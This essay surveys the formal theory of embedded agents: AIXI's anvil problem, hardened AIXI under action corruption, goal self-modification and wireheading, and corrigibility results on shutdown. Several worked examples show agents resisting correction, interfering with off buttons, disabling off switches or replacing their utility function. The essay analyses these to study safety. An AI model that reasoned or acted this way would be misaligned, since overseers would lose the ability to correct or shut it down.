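The two methods differ in Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, where an agent that chooses a whole plan jumps in and one that chooses only its next action may stay on the beach. There are methods in between. A $k$-step planner chooses its next $k$ actions and predicts the rest. Suppose that the crossing takes ten strokes, that the agent expects to make each one with probability 0.9, and that staying put is worth 0.4 and arriving 1. Ignoring discounting and anything it would learn on the way, these are its estimates:

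| Actions the agent chooses | Strokes it has to predict | Value of jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10 | 0.35 |
| Jump and 1 stroke | 9 | 0.39 |
| Jump and 2 strokes | 8 | 0.43 |

The three-step planner jumps and the other two stay on the beach. A wider channel would require a longer plan.

Wyeth's self-trust theorem was meant to replace the "sensible off-policy" condition in the Self-AIXI proof, which in effect assumes that the agent already knows it would swim. Write $\rho$ for the agent's joint model and $\mu^\pi$ for the true universe, in which the agent follows its actual policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$. The agent trusts itself to degree $1-\delta$ if, for every history $h$,

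$$\rho(h) \ge (1-\delta)\,\mu^\pi(h)$$

The theorem applies to deterministic environments. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta$ small enough that an agent with the corresponding degree of self-trust gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward, even though it chooses only one action at a time.

The idea behind it is sound when the self-model correctly predicts the agent's actions in every history, including those the agent never enters. The swimmer would then know that it would swim after jumping, so it would value jumping correctly. In general, if such an agent can't improve its prospects by changing a single action, it can't improve them by changing several actions either.

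The theorem's condition is weaker than that, which matters in the swimmer example. Suppose staying is worth 0.6 and the agent puts 99% of its belief in the true universe, where it follows its rule and stays on the beach. Jumping has zero probability in that universe, so when the agent considers what would happen if it jumped, only the other 1% of its belief counts. If it sinks nine times out of ten in those other universes, jumping seems to be worth 0.1. The agent therefore stays and gets 0.6, when jumping would have given it 1. Raising its self-trust from 99% to 99.99% changes nothing, because the choice depends on its beliefs about jumping, an action it never takes.

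Wyeth found this gap in the proof. As of May 2026, the July 2025 post still described the theorem as "currently broken". Wyeth doubts the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a cooperative oracle, a special kind of reflective oracle, might allow a repair.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves convergence for agents that plan further and further ahead, without relying on self-trust. Such an agent eventually values jumping as if it will make every stroke, and its policy gets arbitrarily close to the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions it has never tried. Planning this way assumes that the agent will control all the later actions in its plan. Wyeth prefers one-step choice because it doesn't assume this, so it also suits an agent whose hardware may fail partway across.

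## Can an agent learn from its sensors that it can be damaged?

An agent that predicts its own actions can allow for the possibility that its hardware will fail, but AIXI can't. Its critics illustrate this with the "anvil problem", in which AIXI runs on an impossibly powerful computer inside a robot. The robot drops an anvil on the computer to see what will happen. AIXI predicts no special danger, because none of its hypotheses allow the world to destroy the process that chooses its actions.

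The gap comes from AIXI's formula, which assumes that AIXI will choose an action at every later step. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender, Rob Bensinger says that AIXI always predicts that its future actions will result from updating on its memories. It cannot consider the possibility that those memories are stored in an object that might break.

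Demski and Garrabrant stress that AIXI, being uncomputable, is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it considers. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) compares the standard model to a barrier with two slits, one for incoming sensory information and one for outgoing motor signals. All three researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI.

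AIXI has hypotheses on which its percepts stop, but Bensinger argues that it would never assign them a high probability. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then stops when the anvil lands needs an extra instruction. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that keeps producing percepts. AIXI's past observations don't change this ratio because both programs fit them equally well.

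Defenders of AIXI reply that it doesn't need the concept of an ending, because a black screen with a reward of 0 forever is an ordinary series of percepts that it could come to expect. The defender in the dialogue says that a good predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever. The critic answers that the experiences before a fatal fall look nothing like a countdown, and that every past run of bad rewards has ended. This part of the dispute is about evidence, and the right experiences might settle it, but no experience can teach AIXI that it will stop choosing.

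### Cameras and punishments

Hutter doubts that the anvil problem would matter in practice. AIXI would see its robot arm through its own camera, much as people see their hands while they write, and would build a model of its hardware from what it saw. The defender in the dialogue adds a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors as percepts. Engineers could also hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI discover that this slows its right arm.

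Bensinger answers that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still treat the transistors as one more object in the room. Watching a second AIXI robot get crushed wouldn't help either. People who see others suffer brain damage can draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes themselves, but AIXI has no such class. A commenter suggested letting several of these robots read one another's percepts. The simplest program that explained all the percepts might then treat every robot alike, so a robot could learn from a crushed robot's percepts to expect garbage after an anvil hits it. It would still assume that it would go on choosing actions.

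Another proposal, which the dialogue attributes to Hutter, is for a trainer to lower AIXI's reward whenever it approaches danger. AIXI would then stay away without understanding why. Bensinger objects that this covers only the dangers the trainers recognise. AIXI would also learn that the trainers are the ones lowering its reward, and would have a reason to test a cliff edge once they had left.

Mild punishments may fail even while the trainers are watching. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step at the top of a cliff. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there is worth 5. The robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the bottom of the cliff pays 1 at every step, which would be worth 10, and otherwise expects to go on earning 0.5. It has learned to expect a single penalty of 0.3 for going over the edge. Jumping is then worth

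$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0.3 = 5.2$$

so the robot jumps. If it expected the fall to end its rewards in the other 90% of cases, jumping would be worth only 0.7. Bensinger concludes that the punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI did.

Bensinger thinks a better design must be possible because people don't drop anvils on their own heads. But small children often do dangerous things unless their parents stop them, and people who cannot feel pain tend to injure themselves badly even though they know they are mortal. Pain resembles the warning signal that Hutter proposes, so human caution is weak evidence that a better design needs a different kind of hypothesis. Bensinger proposes an agent whose hypotheses describe a whole physical world, along with rules that link the agent's percepts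 to parts of that world. He admits that his proposal is still informal.

### The Heating Up game

An agent's thinking can also affect the world without going through its output channel. In Soares's "Heating Up game", an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize by the normal method, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which is designed to take an extremely large amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot, in which case the reward is 0.

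The standard model cannot express this game, because its environments respond only to actions. Suppose one agent has the answer to the hash stored in memory and another must compute it. Both send the same command to the box, but the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. No rule that depends only on the command can produce both results.

Wyeth doesn't think this is a good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn how those computations affect the temperature. Without that control, the game is unfair to it, although with experience it could still predict that it would heat up. Wyeth prefers a version in which the heat makes the hardware take actions the agent didn't choose. AIXI would not learn to predict this, because it plans its later actions rather than predicting them.

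### When the robot does something else

In what Wyeth calls "action corruption", the agent chooses action $a_t$, but the robot executes $a'_t$. A corruption function $f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}a_t, e_{<t})$ gives the probability that the robot executes $a'_t$, given the chosen action and what has happened so far.

What AIXI can learn about corruption depends on whether its memory records the action it chose or the action actually performed. If it records the chosen action, corruption is part of the environment. AIXI records that it chose to move the left arm, observes the right arm move, and learns how the environment responds to that choice. Defenders of AIXI who say that tampering with its chip merely creates another computable environment have this case in mind.

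But a fault inside the computer may change the record too. AIXI's history then contains actions that it would never have chosen, and maximising reward from the start doesn't determine what it should do next. The natural extension is to take the past actions as given and choose the best action from now on. AIXI then learns nothing about its own hardware from its corrupted actions, just as someone who takes over a video game from a friend learns nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes.

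Hutter and Wyeth proposed a different extension, which Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. The agent ignores the record of its actions and recomputes what it would have done. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with ties broken in some fixed way, the recomputed actions are

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 a^*_2 e_2 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

The agent can always calculate its first action $a^*_1$, because that action depends on no history. It uses $a^*_1$ and the percept $e_1$ to calculate $a^*_2$, and continues in this way until it chooses the current action $a^*_t$. If it calculates that it would have moved its left arm at step 5, but its camera showed the right arm moving, it treats the mismatch as a fact about how the world responds when the agent chooses "left".

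To state the theorem about this agent, let $\mu$ be the true environment. Let $\mu_f$ be an altered environment that takes in the chosen actions, corrupts them and responds to the result:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i})$$

Write $f \circ \pi_{\text{hard}}$ for the hardened agent's policy after corruption. The theorem states that this policy, acting in $\mu$, produces every sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI acting in $\mu_f$ without corruption. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the values are equal too:

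$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{hard}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}$$

The hardened agent always chooses $a^*_i$, so the probability of its percepts is the sum above with $a^*_i$ in place of $a_i$. AIXI makes the same choices in $\mu_f$, so the claim follows.

If the corruption and the true environment are both computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn about it as it would about any other environment. The theorem doesn't guarantee a high reward. If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI do badly in $\mu_f$, its hardened version does equally badly under corruption.

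A corollary covers the case in which each percept shows the agent exactly what the robot did, for example through a clear view of the robot's arm. Ignoring the record of executed actions then loses no information, because only one series of executed actions fits any series of percepts. The theorem's equality therefore holds for whole histories as well as for percepts. So Hutter's camera does help, provided that the agent compares the action it sees with the one it would have chosen.

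This suggests a way to deal with the anvil. Engineers first tamper with the computer in harmless ways while the agent watches. The agent learns that physical changes to this machine make the robot do things the agent didn't choose. A simple hypothesis that fits this evidence also predicts that crushing the machine would corrupt its actions permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever, so the agent avoids the anvil. It doesn't need to believe that the machine computes its choices. But it does need to experience minor damage first, and the argument that it would generalise correctly is informal.

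### A robot in a radioactive room

Samuel Alexander suggested to Wyeth the simple case of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer. Suppose that lifting debris in one of these rooms earns a reward of 1 and dropping it earns 0, while work in the corridor always earns 0.5. In the room, the robot drops the debris 80% of the time, whatever it chooses to do, and its memory records what it actually did.

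Ordinary AIXI enters the room and chooses to lift the debris but drops it. Its history now records the action "drop" and a reward of 0, as it would have expected from that action. It still expects to earn 1 by going in and lifting, so it goes back. It never changes its plan and earns 0.2 per visit on average.

Hardened AIXI might start with a 90% belief that the room is harmless, meaning that an attempt to lift fails only 1% of the time. Entering is then worth 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.91, so it goes in. It chooses to lift and sees the debris fall. Its probability that the room scrambles its actions becomes

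$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.90$$

Another visit is now worth only 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the agent works in the corridor.

An agent that predicts its own actions reaches the same decision without recomputing anything. It learns from its history that it usually drops things in that room. It chooses only whether to enter and predicts what it will do afterwards, so it gets the same figures if it starts with the same beliefs. Wyeth argues that such an agent, with a reflective oracle, learns the true values of its actions under corruption if the corruption always leaves each action at least some fixed chance of being taken.

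The two agents differ if the radiation reliably swaps the commands "lift" and "drop". The table shows how they behave once they have learned how the room works. It also shows the behaviour of ordinary AIXI, which never learns this.

| Agent | Room scrambles actions at random | Room always swaps "lift" and "drop" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AIXI | Keeps entering, earns 0.2 | Keeps entering, earns 0 |
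| Hardened AIXI | Stays out, earns 0.5 | Enters and chooses "drop", earns 1 |
| Self-predicting agent | Stays out, earns 0.5 | Stays out, earns 0.5 |

Hardened AIXI can exploit the swap because it learns what follows from each choice. The self-predicting agent instead learns what follows from each executed action, so in the room it would still select "lift", the action it wants the robot to execute, and the robot would drop the debris. Wyeth considers this acceptable, because a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants to take if it has control. Another drawback is that the self-predicting agent stays out of the radioactive room because of doubt about its later actions, and the same doubt kept the swimmer on the beach.

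### An agent that is only a pattern

All these agents still have a policy that runs outside the world and keeps working whatever happens to the robot. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation in two stages. In the first, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory. At each step, the agent's policy proposes its own successor, and the environment returns the one the agent actually gets. A separate computer still runs the code, however long that takes.

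In the second stage, the environment runs the agent too. The model no longer has separate actions and percepts. It has only a series of states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ of the part of the world that began as the agent. A distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, and the value of a series so far is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

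where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the starting state $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those of at most $l$ bits, where $l$ is the longest program its designers are willing to write. Nothing limits its size after that, or protects it from destruction.

Orseau and Ring's example takes place in the Game of Life. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose an unprotected heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, so it lasts 10 steps on average. With a barrier that stops half the gliders, the heart lasts 20 steps on average, so a design with this barrier is the better agent. That design may contain no beliefs about gliders and no representation of its goal. In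 this model, the best agent learns that it is fragile only if learning this helps it score well.

The model also avoids the puzzle of how an agent should reason about itself. It scores each starting state by its results, so the highest-scoring state handles self-reference in whatever way works best. The designers make all the real choices before the first step, when they pick $\pi_1$.

Benja Fallenstein and Soares considered the model a better fit for the real world than the standard one, in work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). But Soares later objected that someone has to supply $\rho$, which already contains the designer's beliefs about the world. A theory of learning is supposed to explain how an agent arrives at such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embedded agency, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.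 Designers using it would choose the program with the highest score, but it gives them no guidance on whether that program should have sensors, a memory or a model of the world.

Orseau and Ring concede much of this. They write that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$", and that hiding the loop of action and percept makes it harder to reason about what an agent does. They present the equation as a precise statement of what AI designers are trying to achieve, which it can be even if it doesn't help with the design.

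### Agents with limited computation

A real agent has to fit inside the world it is learning about. Restricting a universal agent to small, fast environments doesn't achieve this. Soares shows why with a predictor that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. The predictor has to run all of those programs, so it takes more than $t$ steps per turn itself. With a million programs that each used their full allowance, it would take about a million times $t$ steps. Any world that contains the predictor must also take more than $t$ steps per turn, so the predictor gives the real world a probability of zero.

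An agent with a reflective oracle avoids this problem, but Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself, because it has unlimited computing time.

The theorem about hardened AIXI has a similar gap, because it assumes that the agent recomputes its past choices exactly. A real version would use an approximation that improved with more computing time. When it recomputed its past choices, it might find that its earlier, cruder approximation had chosen differently, and classify those earlier choices as corrupted. It might then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption and try to get more. Wyeth hasn't been able to prove this, because the approximations may not improve steadily. Damage may also be easier to learn about than upgrades, since an agent can observe the mistakes it makes when its hardware fails but can't easily predict what a much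 more capable version of itself would choose.

By 2025 Wyeth no longer believed that the theory of AIXI could deal directly with limited computation. An agent that can compute anything has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so a theory of it can't be used to work out when an agent with less computing power should use them. Studying larger and larger computers might not give a single answer either, because the result could depend on how fast the agent's computing power grew relative to its world's. Wyeth adds that critics of AIXI are asking for a lot, since a complete theory of embedded agents would come close to a design for superintelligent AI.

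## Would an agent change its own goal?

An agent's program can change through damage, but an agent that can access its own code could also rewrite its goal. For example, a chess program might change its goal so that every position counts as a win, and it would then no longer need to play well.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected almost all advanced agents to protect their utility functions from modification (*The Basic AI Drives*, 2007). An agent would judge a new goal by its current one, which would usually suffer if the agent later pursued something else. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists an update that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

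Omohundro allowed three exceptions, in which an agent changes its goal because doing so serves its current one. The agent's utility function may refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. It may take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it doesn't use. And an agent in a conflict may benefit from adopting a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and showing this desire to its rivals so that they leave it alone. Omohundro credits this third case to Carl Shulman.

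The argument assumes that the agent foresees how it will behave after the change and that it judges this behaviour by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when either assumption fails.

### Actions that choose the next agent

In their model, every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

The first part of each action, $\check{a}_t$, affects the world as usual. The second part specifies the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that specifies its current policy leaves itself unchanged. In a second version of the model, the action instead specifies the next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, and the agent's next action is the best one according to that function.

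The policies need names because a policy's output includes its choice of successor, and there are always more policies than successors to choose from. Some policies therefore have no name. Computer programs are a natural set of names.

The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any available modification at any step, without penalty. If the agent leaves its goal alone under these conditions, it will also do so when it has fewer opportunities to change it.

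### Three ways to value a change

Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the agent's current utility function and policy, and let $u'$ and $\pi'$ be the ones that the action installs. Everitt and colleagues define three values for an action $a$ after history $h$:

$$Q^{\text{he}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[u'(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(hae)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}(hae)\right]$$

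$$Q^{\text{re}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi'}(hae)\right]$$

The hedonistic agent (he) scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent (ig) scores the whole future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent (re) also scores the whole future with its current function, but predicts that the policy it installs will choose its later actions.

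Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step on average and $\gamma = 0.9$, so keeping its goal is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the switch it would have no reason to choose good moves, and its play would earn only 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

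| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent counts a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as before, so it expects the same total whether or not it switches. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the move it makes while switching and 0.1 at each of the nine later steps, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5. If typing the command also spoils the first move, the total is 1.

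Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, no policy has a higher value than one that switches to the constant function, which gives the maximum score of 1 at every step. This is true whatever else the agent does in the world, however bad. The theorem also holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts how it will behave after the switch. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, and so might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it no longer cares whether anyone shuts it down. The hedonistic agent changes how it scores its percepts, whereas an agent with a delusion box fakes the percepts themselves.

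The second theorem concerns two policies that act identically in the world and differ only in the successor they name at one step. The ignorant agent gives both the same value, provided that past modifications don't affect how the available policies act, so it has no reason either to modify itself or to avoid doing so. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Suppose the route over the rock would earn 0.61 at the first step instead of 0.60, and the damaged rover would earn 0.1 per step from then on. An ignorant rover values the route at 6.01 and takes it, while a realistic one values it at 1.51 and drives around. Agents built on the assumption that their actions can't affect them are typically ignorant, and AIXI in the anvil problem is the familiar example.

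### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The third theorem is the formal version of Omohundro's argument. Let the first policy, $\pi_1$, be optimal for the realistic value with the original utility function $u_1$. Then at every later step, whatever percepts have arrived, the policy in force at that time chooses an action as good by $u_1$ as the one $\pi_1$ would have chosen:

$$Q^{\text{re}}_1(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q^{\text{re}}_1(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

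The proof is by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption. Now suppose the agent has acted optimally through step $t$, and at step $t$ it installs a successor that would act badly after some percept $e'$. The agent could have made the same move in the world and installed $\pi_1$ instead. This would have been at least as good after every percept, and better after $e'$. Since the agent gives $e'$ a positive probability, it would also have been better on average. So the action at step $t$ wasn't optimal, which contradicts the supposition.

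For example, a faulty successor might play as well as the original except after one reply, which the opponent makes with a probability of 1% and after which the successor would play badly and lose 2 points. Installing it loses 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018 points. An exact optimiser won't accept even this small loss when a successor without the fault is available.

Everitt and colleagues concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by $u_1$, because the realistic value is defined as expected utility by $u_1$. The theorem's main use is to show which conditions the argument needs:

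1. Percepts and utilities depend on what the agent does in the world, and not on which policy or utility function it has installed.
2. The agent knows what every modification would do.
3. The first policy is exactly optimal, and the agent gives every possible percept some probability.
4. The conclusion is on-policy. It covers only histories that the agent's own actions can lead to.

Omohundro's example of an agent that adopts a taste for revenge violates the first condition, because the agent's rivals respond to its utility function itself. If they would cut its earnings from 0.6 to 0.3 per step unless it could credibly threaten them, then by the old goal's standard, adopting the new goal is worth 6 and keeping the old one is worth 3.

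Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to relax the second condition, so that an agent would have to learn what its modifications do. The third condition is also demanding, because an agent whose estimates are off by 0.02 could install the faulty successor without noticing the loss. The fourth allows a successor to play nonsense in positions it could reach only through moves it never makes. This is harmless until something else causes one of those moves, as the radiation did for the robot in the disaster site.

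Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will keep acting optimally by its original goal, not that the goal written in its code will stay the same. A realistic agent may install a faster program that makes the same choices. It may also replace its utility function, as long as its actions stay optimal by the old one. For any ordinary policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one that policy would take, and 0 otherwise. The chess agent could adopt such a function for its own policy and make the same moves as before, but no longer in order to win.

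### Ties, and worlds that read the agent's code

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already proved a similar result. Hibbard's model-based agent has no reason to use a delusion box, and the paper proves that it also won't rewrite its utility function and then use the box. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy in a tie. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the trouble of modifying itself for no gain.

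Everitt and colleagues object that this shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. They add that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant chess agent values both options at 6, so the tie-breaking rule makes it keep its goal. But the rule wouldn't protect the ignorant rover's goal, because the rover values the route over the rock 0.01 higher.

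An agent that never changes its policy can still learn. Hibbard adds that an agent has to judge a predictive model by its past record, and can judge only a new utility function or discount factor by the future it would lead to.

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents that are closely modelled on AIXI and can modify themselves, in an environment that can read their code. They introduced the "Simpleton Gambit" to find out whether such agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. According to *Simpleton Gambit*, a short reference entry, the environment offers an agent more reward than it could get any other way if it makes itself able to take only one default action. Reward then depends on the agent's code, so the first condition above fails.

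A realistic reward-maximiser accepts if it trusts the offer. Suppose the gambit gives a reward of 1 per step forever if the offer is genuine and nothing if it isn't, while declining is worth 6. Accepting is worth $10p$, where $p$ is the agent's probability that the offer is genuine, so it accepts when $p$ is above 0.6. If it accepts an offer that isn't genuine, it gets nothing and can no longer do anything about it. Omohundro's argument doesn't rule this out, because the agent expects the gambit to serve its goal.

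In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. They conclude that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would then, under reasonable circumstances, behave like an agent whose only task is to survive. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 5% chance of a fatal rewrite at each step, the box is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, compared with 10 if there were no such risk. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3.1 points of reward to protect itself.

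### When the protected goal is wrong

Keeping a goal is only desirable if the goal is right, and Everitt and colleagues draw three uncomfortable consequences from their theorem.

If the designers made a mistake in $u_1$, the agent will resist correction. Suppose the makers of the chess agent decide that it should go easy on children. Measured by $u_1$, the corrected agent would earn 0.3 per step, or 3 in total instead of 6, so the agent would give up as much as 3 points to block the update. Everitt and colleagues state this consequence without proving it, since their model includes only changes that the agent makes to itself. The same reasoning applies if the agent can predict the update and has some way to prevent it.

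An agent may also freeze a goal that its designers meant it to learn. If learning overwrites the utility function, a realistic agent will judge the new function by its current one, see the change as a mistake, and modify itself to stop learning. Whether this happens depends on how the designers implement learning. Hibbard describes a design by Daniel Dewey in which the agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. Suppose a cleaner with this design thinks its owner is equally likely to want old papers kept or thrown away. Its fixed goal already includes this uncertainty, so it has a reason to ask first, which satisfies the owner every time instead of the half it would get right by guessing.

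The third consequence is that the agent may remove any forced exploration. Suppose that, at the machine with two levers, it believes the right lever gives a reward of 0.62 and the left one 0.3, and a rule makes it pull the left lever one time in ten. By its own estimate, the rule reduces its reward by 0.032 per step, or 0.32 in total, so a realistic agent deletes the rule. If the left lever actually gives 1, the agent may never find out. It would keep any exploration whose benefits it expected to outweigh the lost reward.

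### Conditions for accepting correction

In 2015 Nate Soares and co-authors called agents that accept correction "corrigible". As *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* paraphrases their conditions, such an agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its goal.

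The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that these conditions are hard to meet together. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates his theorem, which concerns an agent that can leave its button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley makes six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory. A less standard one is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

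For the chess agent, running is worth 6 and being off is worth 0. Suppose its off button has a 50% chance of being pressed if it does nothing and a 10% chance if it interferes. Doing nothing is then worth 3 and interfering is worth 5.4, so the agent prefers to interfere. The designers could add a reward of 7 for being off, but then the agent would try to get its button pressed. Only a reward of 6 makes it indifferent, and the required reward changes whenever the value of running changes.

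### Requests as evidence

One reply is to give the agent a goal that correction helps it achieve. In the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors published in 2017, a robot wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.2. If the person knows which case holds and will switch the robot off in the bad one, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.6. A realistic agent with this goal therefore keeps its off switch working. But if the person pressed the switch at random half the time, leaving it alone would be worth only 0.1, so the robot would do better to disable it.

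Thorstad uses a similar point against Thornley's theorem. A request to shut down is evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong, so an agent that takes this into account may prefer to be off. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind ignoring a request, so it wouldn't meet Thornley's assumption about interference. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

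This objection fails for the chess agent, because its makers' concern for children is irrelevant to winning. It is stronger for systems trained on human writing and approval, which may well have goals that overlap with ours. How much the overlap would help depends on which goals those systems end up with, and neither the theorem nor the objection establishes that.

### Agents without a preference for a longer life

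Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer one. Thorstad describes experiments from 2026 in which Carissa Cullen and co-authors trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to choose almost at random between the available lengths, and collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they got.

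Thorstad objects that this lowers performance. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10. An ordinary agent prolongs the game and gets 10 coins. Thornley's kind of agent prolongs it half the time and averages 5.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, it averages 50.5, and the gap keeps growing without limit as the long game offers more. Cullen and co-authors know that their measure of usefulness, which compares the agent only with others that run equally long, differs from the number of coins it collects. The objection matters most where a longer run would do a lot of good, because an agent that sacrifices nothing to run longer will miss those runs too.

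### A goal that scores refusal but rewards acceptance

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid this drawback by converting an existing goal into a corrigible one. The paper's example is a grid world where the shortest path to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the path disables the tile. An agent that only wants to reach the target will take the shortest path and ignore any request. If its designers forbid it from ignoring requests, it will make a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may go back to the tile to trigger one.

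The transformation first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so using resources to prevent a request would be wasteful. The designers then replace the goal so that the agent's reward for an action is the value the action would have under the old goal *if the agent refused all updates*, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it actually accepts them.

Suppose that the direct path is worth 8 points and the detour 6, that a request comes on half of the direct runs, and that a run that ends in shutdown is worth nothing. With $\delta = 0.1$, the values are:

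| Action | Old goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Direct path, accept | 4 | 8.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 6 | 6.1 |

The best action under the transformed goal is to take the direct path and accept a request if one comes, as the designers wanted.

The transformed agent also has a discount factor of zero, so it cares only about its next reward. In the realistic value function, $\gamma = 0$ removes the term that contains the next policy, so the agent has no reason to protect its goal. The agent still takes long-term results into account, because its reward is a predicted value that includes them. It receives this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by tampering with its goal.

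Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for every original goal that places no intrinsic value on its own survival. Until the first request arrives, an agent with the transformed goal also achieves the original goal as well as an agent with the original goal would, provided that the world responds only to an agent's actions and not to its goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem needed a similar condition. Hudson expects that the corrigible agent would often do better if this condition failed, since people may be more willing to cooperate with it.

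The guarantee doesn't hold if the agent loses nothing by disabling the update channel, because the transformation then gives it no reason not to. Engineers therefore have to make sure that disabling the channel always leaves the agent worse off. Extending the guarantee to successors requires a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and Hudson doesn't offer a complete one. In a realistic system, a neural network would also have to estimate the values in the table. Training it for accuracy may reward it for steering the agent towards actions that are easy to predict, though Hudson suggests a way to remove this incentive.

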